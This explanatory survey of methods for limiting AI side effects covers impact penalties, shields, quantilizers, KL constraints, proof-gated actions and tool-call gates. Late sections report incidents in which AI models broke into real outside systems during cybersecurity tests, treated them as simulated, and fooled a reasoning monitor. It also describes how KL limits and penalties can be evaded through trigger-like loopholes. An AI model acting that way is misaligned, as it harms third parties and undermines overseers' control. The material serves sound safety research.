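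Krakovna was not convinced that catastrophes mostly come from seeking power, since pandemics and accidental nuclear wars don't require anyone to take over the world. In Krakovna's example, an AI designs new viruses in a laboratory and carelessly lets one escape. If the penalty were based on the AI's ability to earn its task reward, the AI would be penalised for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its task, but not for causing the pandemic. Turner accepts that an AI could cause a disaster by mismanaging a power grid, and claims only that the pressure towards catastrophe usually comes from seeking power. Even if that is right, a penalty on gaining power would not penalise the AI for the escaped virus or the poison from the chemical plant.

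Shah also objected that the penalty limits how well the AI can pursue its own goal, while the aim is for people to remain able to pursue theirs. The penalty could protect that ability by keeping the AI's power low, but Shah doubted that it would do so unless it was strict enough to stop the AI from doing anything.

Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the best policies for most reward functions tend to keep options open and gain power. Their theorems assume an agent that acts optimally and observes its whole environment. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such results do not establish that AI agents with a wide variety of goals would try to take power from people, a premise the argument for catastrophe needs. The conjecture about catastrophes goes further than the theorems, and in 2020 Turner gave it a 70% chance of being true.

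Turner has since added a warning to the posts that make this case. The posts treat a reward function as the agent's goal, which Turner now considers a serious misconception. In Turner's newer view, rewards shape an AI during training, but the trained AI need not be trying to maximise them. If so, results about the best policy for a reward are less useful for predicting what a trained AI will do.

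### Are impact measures worth pursuing?

Turner had asked for reasons for pessimism after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the central problems of alignment. Several answers were more about whether impact measures would be useful than about loopholes. Daniel Filan suspected that a workable measure would need a description of the world much like the one people use when they judge what matters. Getting that description might take as much human input as teaching an AI people's values, in which case designers could skip the impact measure. Filan called this an impression rather than a firm belief.

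Wei Dai, another contributor, pointed out that AUP aims to prevent catastrophes and may allow smaller harms. An AI that was safe only because of AUP would therefore be unsuitable for ordinary work, such as inventing a better product. It would make sense only for tasks that reduce the risk of human extinction, where people might accept smaller harms. Shah's main concern was the conflict between safety, usefulness and independence from human values.

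Krakovna listed some of the most detailed concerns but did not conclude that the work should stop. A measure could depend partly on human values and still be worthwhile if designing it was easier than teaching an AI everything people value. Krakovna recommended testing impact measures in larger environments, such as Atari games, and helped develop the future-task method the next year. The SafeLife experiments later showed that AUP could reduce side effects outside tiny grids, but they didn't test whether it could restrain an agent capable of defeating it.

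A contributor called Vaniver expected impact measures to be part of a solution but not to bring one much closer. Vaniver still saw value in the research, having learned from relative reachability how much a measure of change depends on choosing the right description of the world. Asking people how different two situations are, instead of which is better, might be another way to teach an AI what matters.

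Turner did not present AUP as a reliable check on power-seeking in 2022, but it is still used as one safeguard among several. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks a version of it below three other safety objectives. Evading the low-impact objective would not by itself satisfy the other three, but a subagent might evade those in the same way if they apply only to the original agent.

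## Can an agent be confined to actions known to be safe?

Because an agent may find ways around an impact penalty, designers can instead block harmful actions. They also have to block earlier actions that would leave the agent with only harmful options. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

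### Computing a safe set

A *safe set* is a set of states from which the agent can always avoid the forbidden states, whatever else happens. To compute one, designers need a list of the forbidden states and a model that gives, for every other state and action, all the states that might come next. A program then works as follows:

1. It starts with all the states that are not forbidden.
2. It removes each state from which no action is sure to lead to a state in the current set.
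3. It repeats step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

Suppose a delivery robot works near a staircase. The landing is wet, so the robot may slide towards the stairs when it tries to turn back. The model has five states:

| State | Where "forward" leads | Where "back" leads |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Hall | Dock |
| Hall | Landing | Dock |
| Landing | Top step | Hall or top step |
| Top step | Bottom of the stairs | Landing or bottom of the stairs |
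| Bottom of the stairs (forbidden) | – | – |

The program starts with the first four states. On the first pass it removes the top step, because either action might send the robot down the stairs. The landing stays, since going forward leads to the top step, which was still in the set. On the second pass it removes the landing, because both actions might lead to the top step. The third pass removes nothing, because the robot can go back to the dock from the hall and can stay at the dock. The safe set is the dock and the hall, and in the hall the robot may go back but not forward.

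A robot on the landing has not fallen and might still return to the hall, but the program removes the landing because that return is not certain.

The program always finishes, because there are finitely many states and each pass except the last removes at least one. It also finds the largest possible safe set. In any group of states where the agent could stay forever, every state has an action that is sure to keep the agent in the group. No state in the group can therefore be the first one removed, so the program keeps them all.

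Requiring certainty can leave an agent with very few permitted actions. If the robot had even a tiny chance of skidding onto the landing whenever it moved in the hall, the hall would also count as unsafe, and the robot could never leave its dock.

### Enforcing the result with a shield

A *shield* is a component that keeps the agent inside the safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put it. A shield in front of the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield behind the agent checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

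The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and learns to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must stay as it is for at least three seconds. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres flow out whether it is open or closed.

The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 93 litres, three seconds of the fastest inflow and no outflow would bring the level to 99. At 94 it could reach 100, and the agent would not be allowed to close the valve in time. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

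Computing this shield required a model with 602 states, which cover the water level and recent valve settings. The model omits how the heater uses energy, which the agent has to learn. A shield can therefore be much simpler than the agent, and it does not depend on how the agent works. It also protects the tank during training, while the agent is still making mistakes.

A shield behind the agent, which replaces any unsafe action the agent proposes, has to stay in place after training. If designers give the agent a negative reward for proposing unsafe actions, it might still propose some after training. If they instead give it the reward that the replacement action earned, it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them.

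Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation in any environment that fits the model. They also prove that it blocks as little as possible, because each action it blocks could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model, whatever the agent did afterwards.

Both proofs assume that the model is accurate. If a faulty pipe let in 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. The construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, so the guarantee does not cover the faulty pipe. Designers can guard against this by assuming a wider range of inflows, but the shield then blocks more actions.

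The same is true of the subagents that defeat impact penalties. If the model leaves out the possibility of a robot building a helper, the shield won't stop the robot from building one. If the model includes helpers and places no limits on what they might do, the shield will stop the robot from building them, and also from building any useful machine that the model doesn't distinguish from a helper.

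*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) explains that in large environments, a shield also needs a lot of time and memory to check every state and action in advance. Its method instead works out, while the agent is running, which states the agent could soon reach, and checks only those. The researchers tested it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where the shield had to prevent collisions.

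### Listing what is permitted

The designers of the tank listed what must never happen and allowed everything else, whereas a *whitelist* contains only what may happen. Turner proposed one in *Worrying about the Vase*, with entries for kinds of change, such as a closed door becoming an open door. Turner's agent was penalized for any change not on the list, and a stricter version would block unlisted changes.

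The robot may break the vase if the designers forget to include it in a list of forbidden changes. If they leave doors off a whitelist, the robot stays in its room, and the designers can see what to add. A whitelist is therefore safer when nobody can list every possible harm, but it may need many additions before the agent is useful.

A whitelist alone does not account for what a permitted change may lead to. It might allow the delivery robot to move from the hall to the landing, since moving between rooms is normally harmless, and the robot could then slide down the stairs. Designers can solve this by treating every unlisted change as forbidden and computing a safe set from those forbidden changes.

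Entries can also be too broad. Allowing "file becomes deleted file" is fine for temporary files but disastrous for somebody's tax records, so the designers have to divide the entries more finely. Permissions for software tools, which a later section covers, raise the same difficulty. If the list applied to all changes, and not just the agent's own, it would also bring back interference, since the agent would try to stop other people from doing anything unlisted.

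### Capping the expected cost

Where no action is completely safe, designers have to accept some risk. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the designers set a cap, d. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy:

expected total cost ≤ d

The designers choose the cap, and a learning algorithm can find the penalty weight λ that enforces it. As described earlier, λ is the rate at which expected reward would rise if the cap were loosened.

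Suppose a disaster has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the cap on expected cost is 0.01. The expected cost then equals the chance of a disaster, so a plan with a 1% chance of disaster is within the cap. If the agent takes that risk in 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The agent also has a reason to use up the whole allowance. Suppose a safe plan earns 4, and a risky plan earns 10 but has a 5% chance of disaster. Always taking the risky plan breaks the cap, because its expected cost is 0.05. But the agent may choose between the plans at random. If it picks the risky plan 20% of the time, the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which just meets the cap, and the expected reward is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. The best policy under the cap therefore takes the risky plan in one run out of five.

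Designers can give a disaster a harm score of 1,000, which lowers its permitted chance to one in 100,000. The agent then has to estimate very small chances correctly, with few or no disasters to learn from. Designers can also set a separate cap for each kind of harm, so that the agent can't offset a larger risk of fire by breaking fewer cups. A cap of zero allows no chance of harm, the same requirement that left the robot in its dock.

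### Choosing among the things a trusted person might do

Unlike safe sets and caps, a *quantilizer* doesn't need a description of the harm, because it relies on a trusted source of actions, such as a person whose actions are usually harmless. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's paper, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

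An AI that maximised profit would choose the most profitable plan, even if that plan crashed the market. A quantilizer starts from the plans that a trusted trader might choose and ranks them by expected profit. It keeps the top-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the trader's choices, then picks one at random, with the same relative probabilities as the trader.

Let P(a) be the chance that the trader chooses plan a, and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer does. The plans it keeps have a total chance of q under P. To bring this total up to 1, the quantilizer multiplies the chance of each plan it keeps by 1/q. It never chooses any of the others. (A plan on the borderline may be kept in part.) So for every plan:

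Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm the plan causes, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives:

sum of Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · sum of P(a) · c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the trader's. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the trader's, even if nobody knows what c is.

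With q at 0.01, the factor is 100. If the trader would cause a crash once in 100,000 times, the quantilizer would cause a crash at most once in 1,000. The risk reaches this limit only if every plan that leads to a crash is among the most profitable 1%. In that case, an AI that maximised profit might cause a crash every time.

The bound is useful only if the trusted source is much safer than the quantilizer has to be. If the trader caused a crash one time in 100, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 might always cause one. The bound is also weak when good plans are rare. The quantilizer is likely to choose a plan that the trader would think of one time in a million only if q is about one in a million, and the bound then allows a million times the trader's expected harm.

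A quantilizer can also fail on long tasks. Suppose a crash requires three unusual orders in a row, and the trader places each of them 1% of the time. The trader then places all three one time in a million. If the quantilizer chooses each order separately, and the unusual order always looks the most profitable, it will place all three every time. If it chooses whole plans instead, the factor stays at 100, so it places all three at most one time in 10,000.

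The derivation also requires that costs are never negative. Suppose half of the trader's plans do 1 unit of harm to other people and the other half do 1 unit of good. The trader's expected cost is then 0, so the bound of 100 times that cost is also 0. But if the harmful plans are more profitable, the quantilizer will choose only those, and its expected cost will be 1.

Finally, a plan has to do the same harm whoever carries it out. One trader who sells a large holding may do no damage, but a million copies of a quantilizer that each sell one on the same morning may cause a crash.

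### Staying close to an imitation of people

Developers of language models use a related method. They first train a model to predict human-written text, then train it further to earn rewards, minus a penalty that grows as it moves away from the original model. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This measure was useless for comparing whole worlds with and without an AI, but it works for comparing two policies that can take the same actions.

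If an agent always takes an action that the original model would take with probability p, this adds log₂(1/p) bits to the divergence. When p is one in a billion, that is about 30 bits, so a strict limit keeps the agent from doing things the original model would be very unlikely to do. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, from its trusted source.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why keeping an agent close to a learned imitation of people protects less than it seems to. In situations missing from its training data, the imitation is uncertain about what people would do, so it may give some probability to actions they would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of one in 1,000, an agent that always takes the action diverges from the imitation by only about 10 bits, although its divergence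 from the people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an ideal imitator. It assigns a weight to every computer program that might describe how people act, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that fits the data can be altered by adding an instruction to pursue the highest reward once some event, E, has happened. The original and altered programs make the same predictions until E happens, so they fit any data from before E equally well.

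If the added instruction takes only 20 bits, for example, the altered programs together have at least about one millionth of the total weight. After E, the agent can therefore pursue a nearly maximal reward at a divergence of at most 20 bits, however long it acts. This is true even if the people the imitator learned from would never behave that way.

More data helps very little. E can be any event that has not happened before, and a simple event takes only a short instruction. As the agent sees more of the world, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

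Nobody can build this ideal imitator, and the theorem shows that a dangerous policy can satisfy the limit, but not that training would find it. The danger also depends on the reward being flawed, so that an agent must do something harmful to earn nearly all of it. As a practical test, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent while keeping its behaviour close to that of the language model Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral still assigned some probability to simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and considered the models of 2024 too weak to show the full problem.

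The theorem also matters for quantilizers, because designers would probably use a learned imitation as the trusted source. The bound on the quantilizer's expected harm would then be a multiple of the imitation's expected harm, which could be much higher than that of the people it imitates.

Other measures of closeness can be worse. A common one, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of outcomes under two policies. An agent kept within 0.01 of a perfect imitation of people could still do something terrible 1% of the time, as can an agent under a cap on expected cost.

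Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of giving some probability to everything it can't rule out. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory this avoids the problem, but the method is too demanding to compute exactly, so they could not test it.

### Requiring a proof before the agent acts

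A shield works with a small model that designers write by hand. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a more ambitious family of approaches, each with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm. The world model can leave out details that don't matter for the specification, but it should cover every possible effect that does.

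In one version, the AI must submit a plan to a program called a *gatekeeper* before acting, along with a proof that the plan is safe. If the gatekeeper verifies the proof, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over. The AI doesn't have to be simple or trustworthy, because a false proof fails the check.

This is practical only if checking a proof is much easier than finding it. In the staircase example, the program had to examine four states over several passes to find the safe set. To check that set, it only has to confirm that the dock and the hall are not forbidden and that each has an action that is sure to stay in the set. Researchers call such easily checked evidence a *certificate*. For systems with too many states to list, an AI can search for a mathematical function that serves as the certificate.

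A proof still shows only that the plan is safe in the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that sound models based on physical laws remain hard to construct. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, adds that a model can predict accurately and still lead to unsafe decisions, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can carry over into the plan. For instance, a model might be right on 99.9% of ordinary days and wrong on the day of a flood. A model that includes people has to allow for everything they might do in response to the AI, but if it allows for too much, the AI cannot prove that anything is safe.

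### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a system has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), launched by Dalrymple in 2024. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. It was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

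In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the programme later cancelled its plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI for this work. General models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the team's £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects share £22 million to produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. One of the goals is to contain AI agents. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical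 systems, but first-round projects, including one on drug supply chains, are continuing to their planned end. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Most of the funding now goes towards proving properties of what AI produces, especially code, instead of checking each action an AI takes. This goal is narrower but more achievable, because computer scientists can describe exactly how a processor runs a program, which nobody can do for a city or an economy.

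Ammann's thesis still discusses specifications for actions, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to the system doing nothing. This limit again uses the inaction baseline, and proving that an action meets it would not remove the baseline's weaknesses, such as allowing a crash when doing nothing would also cause one.

### Is the proof or the specification harder?

Until recently, the proofs took so much work that few people had reason to worry about the specifications. According to Anthropic, verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes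 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). A computer can check them, though they are too long for anyone to read in full.

The libraries came from a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes instead of a sample. They show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs use a model of a particular kind of processor running Linux.

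This specification was unusually easy to write, because "does not crash" means the same for every program and the fuzz tests already existed. It also leaves a lot out, since a file-compression library could satisfy it and still return the wrong file every time.

People often make mistakes when they specify what a particular program should do. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 tasks in which an AI has to write code and prove that it meets a specification. They found arguable errors in the reference specifications of 80 tasks, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. For any of these tasks, an AI could have written the wrong program and still correctly proved that it met the specification.

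Starting from existing tests does not make the work automatic. Galois' *FVSpec*, a benchmark that ARIA funded, collected 11,039 tests from real Python projects and had AI models translate them into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For each test, the models have to reproduce Python's behavior and work out the general rule the test was meant to check.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this work being difficult, but the audit of CLEVER supports their conclusion. They also point out that writing a formal description is useful even without a complete proof. One developer at Anthropic had Claude formally describe a software toolkit, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes.

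Assumptions about the layers beneath a program can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified data-compression program revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software the program needs to run. The proof did not cover the runtime.

For ordinary software, writing the specification is now usually harder than proving that the software meets it, but for physical systems the proof can be hard too. Ammann writes that it may not be feasible to prove by conventional means that a neural network will keep a power grid stable, so the programme is also working on certificates that an AI can learn.

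Avoiding harmful side effects is the hardest requirement to specify, because "does not damage anything people care about" lacks the exact meaning of "does not crash" and requires deciding which changes matter. Some researchers hope to write the specification in terms of boundaries, so that an agent would have to prove only that it stays out of what belongs to others. People would also have to agree on how much risk to accept. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems, because a proof can show that a plan's risk is below one in a million but not whether the people who bear that risk would agree to it.

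## How are the effects of tool-using language models limited?

A language model acts through *tool calls*, short written requests such as "cancel this reservation" that ordinary software carries out. Most of the methods described so far are hard to apply to such an agent. To compute a safe set or relative reachability, a program needs a list of the world's possible states, and nobody can list every state of a mailbox, a company's files and the websites an agent might visit.

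Tool-using agents also have no obvious no-op. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one, doing nothing leaves the customer without a seat. The agent also can't observe many of its effects. It can check that an email went out, but not who forwarded it.

An agent sometimes can't tell whether an action worked, and if the action was a payment, repeating it could mean paying twice. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a study by Li in which leading agents repeated the action in 56 to 74% of cases where the result of the first attempt was still unknown or the same request had arrived twice.

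An agent often has only a few dozen tools, so people can describe what each tool does even if they can't list the states of the world. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets providers label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, but these labels are only advisory. A census of 98,291 tools, cited by Kovalenko and Redchych, found that many tools have these labels but that the labels are too coarse to describe what a call does.

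### Scoring how far an agent could undo a call

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use more detailed labels to block calls that would be hard to undo. A person assigns the labels to each tool by hand:

| What the label means | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the call | None in the airline tests | w |
| The same tool can reverse the call while some condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
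| Another call makes up for it, at a cost | Changing a flight and paying the fare difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| The call uses something up for good | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| The call affects something outside the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

Here w is the *anchor weight*, a number up to 1 that records how confident the person is in the label. The loss represents whatever the agent can't recover, such as a cancellation fee. Suppose changing a flight has an anchor weight of 0.9 and changing it back has a loss of 0.2. The score is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.72.

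Before each call that would change data, POLAR looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step makes the score 0. If POLAR finds no sequence, or the score is below 0.80, its gate blocks the call and sends a fixed refusal. The gate would therefore block the flight change, which scores 0.72. If the loss were 0.1, the score would be 0.81 and the call would go ahead.

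The gate resembles a shield, but it doesn't simulate what the call would lead to or test whether the call can actually be undone. It also relies on complete labels. If somebody labels a call as reversible but forgets to record that it also notifies another company, POLAR may approve the call. Such labels work best for narrow tools. A tool that runs any code the model writes might count the lines in a file or delete the file, so no single label fits it.

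### What the gate did to performance

The researchers tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Each of six models attempted 150 runs per business, with and without the gate. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average task reward, which can range from 0 to 1:

| Model | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
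| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, POLAR raised it for the four models that had done worst without POLAR and lowered it for the two strongest. On shop tasks, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, because these affect something outside the system. Customers often want these, so blocking them is like a robot refusing to make an omelette because it would break eggs. POLAR can also ask the customer for confirmation instead of refusing, which might suit a shop better, but the researchers' records were too incomplete to compare the two approaches.

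The labels may contribute little even to the gains on airline tasks. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the researchers allowed only calls that another tool exactly reverses. The airline has no such calls, so the gate blocked nearly every change, yet the reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full POLAR. Blocking every change can raise the score when the right outcome of many tasks is to change nothing. *Designing for Doubt* cites a finding that an agent giving only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, the predecessor of this benchmark, more than GPT-4o.

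Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls across the experiments, and nobody independently checked which would have been harmful.

### Teaching a model what its tools do

POLAR blocks calls from outside and leaves the model unchanged. Kovalenko and Redchych instead trained small models to be more careful. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks, and gave each tool one of four labels:

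- *Pure* tools only calculate, for example by turning "next Friday" into a date.
- *Read* tools look something up without changing it.
- *Write* tools make changes that the agent can correct later.
- *Destructive* tools delete data, reach other people or move money.

Sending an email counts as destructive. The mailbox only gains a message, but the recipients can't unread it.

A program replays each run and checks that the user confirmed every destructive call, that the agent didn't repeat a call that would take effect a second time, and that it read the current data before changing anything. These checks are derived from the labels, so no person or second model has to judge the run. Before training, the base model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in the main test.

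Training on correct examples raised the success rate of the model Qwen3-4B from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of tasks. On new kinds of tasks, with irrelevant tools added as distractions, the rate rose from 52% to 81%. In an online shop whose tools the model had never seen, it rose from 74% to 83%. Adding examples of mistakes to avoid did not raise these rates further.

The model had learned to ask for confirmation before using particular tools, but it lost much of this habit with the new tools, which had different names. Including the labels in the tool descriptions helped only a little. A gate like POLAR's doesn't have this problem, because it treats every labelled tool the same way whether or not the model has seen it before.

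Training can also make a model too cautious. A small model learned not to use its tools from public training data that contained many stock refusals. Its score on part of a standard test of tool use fell from 88.0 to 31.4, then recovered to 84.8 after the researchers filtered out the refusals.

### When reading something has consequences

Both sets of labels class reading as harmless, although opening a message can send its author a read receipt and some laboratory tests use up the sample. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents notice when reading prevents a later change.

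The experiment used 60 short stories in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time once, but cannot change any fact it has learned from them. In one story, a dance goes ahead only if a dragon head was on the troupe's van and the agent sends the troupe to the right gate. A notice names the gate, and a photo shows whether anyone loaded the head, which is 30% likely. An agent that reads only the notice can travel back, load the head itself and be certain of success. If it looks at the photo first, there is a 70% chance that it sees the head left behind and can no longer change that, so its chance of success falls to 30%.

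Five models played 20,520 episodes in total. In half of the stories, the agent should leave one record unread. The results for those stories were:

| Model | Read the harmful record | Read it despite notes on what each record rules out | Success without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 4% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 12% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0% | 67% |
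| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 81% | 45% |

The best possible policy succeeded 91% of the time. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seemed to understand the rule. After reading a harmful record, they almost always gave up the change that this had ruled out, or tried the change while stating that it would fail. They also played almost perfectly under a different rule that made reading harmless. Their mistake was failing to consider the consequence before they read.

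Adding one sentence to the rule, reminding the models that reading can make some changes impossible, prevented a third to a half of the three models' mistakes. Putting the same general reminder under every record reduced their mistake rates to 3%, 6% and 1%, although it didn't indicate which record to avoid. The models still read the records they needed. These results suggest that a warning works much better at the point of decision than in general instructions. They don't show how often agents make such mistakes in practice, because time travel is far from ordinary office work.

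### Pausing when something is missing

An agent that is unsure what a tool call will do can stop and ask. *Designing for Doubt* argues that developers discourage this. Most tests of agents reward finishing the task, so an agent that guesses a missing detail and happens to be right scores as well as one that checked. Some tests give a zero both to an agent that stops to ask and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. The paper calls the resulting tendency to go ahead *compliance bias*.

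Its alternative is *informed abstention*, in which the agent holds back its next call, names what is missing and takes a definite step to resolve it. Three kinds of gap should trigger a pause:

- *Missing information*: a user asks for a bonus for Sarah without giving an amount or saying which Sarah. The agent should ask for those details.
- *An unconfirmed situation*: the agent can't tell whether its last action worked. It should make one limited check, then continue or hand the task to a person.
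- *Missing authority*: the next call would make a binding commitment that nobody has approved. The agent should explain the consequences and ask for approval.

The triggers for asking a person come from each tool's requirements and from written policy, not from the model's confidence. Asking can then serve as the cautious default where there is no natural no-op, as long as waiting does no harm.

In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, software that enforced these pauses blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability on user-authorized tasks was 75 to 92%. Designers can make the software stricter or more lenient, which involves the same trade-off as choosing a penalty weight. But an agent asks for help only if it or the software around it detects a gap, and both may miss the gap if the agent has misunderstood its situation.

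### Models that took real systems for simulations

Several incidents in 2026 involved such a misunderstanding. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described an exercise without internet access and didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to touch, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open.

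Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. By Mythos 5's own account, publishing the software would not have broken a rule limiting it to the exercise, because it treated everything it could reach as part of the exercise.

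When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue.

The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with changes. At one point in the incident, they gave Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its target was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful step about as often as before. When told explicitly that the system was real, it did not use its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Evidence that a system is real may therefore not be enough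 to keep an agent within its limits if the agent can treat the question as uncertain and carry on.

A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope became less effective as the model took more turns after it. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder. The timing of the warning also made a large difference in Zhang's experiment.

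Another model had started attacking unrelated systems after its assigned target shut down. In replays where the instructions let it end a failed task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering the shutdown. This supports the case for letting models abstain.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The models were working on hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, and they did not try to hide what they did. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear what they would do in a real system.

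These results support limits that don't depend on the agent's account of its environment. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour in tests. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

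Isolation is also impossible when a task requires the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorized actions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 such actions in its tests, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the others by Mythos 5.

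### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then designed a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorized target when given a very difficult or impossible task. Fast Company Middle East reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

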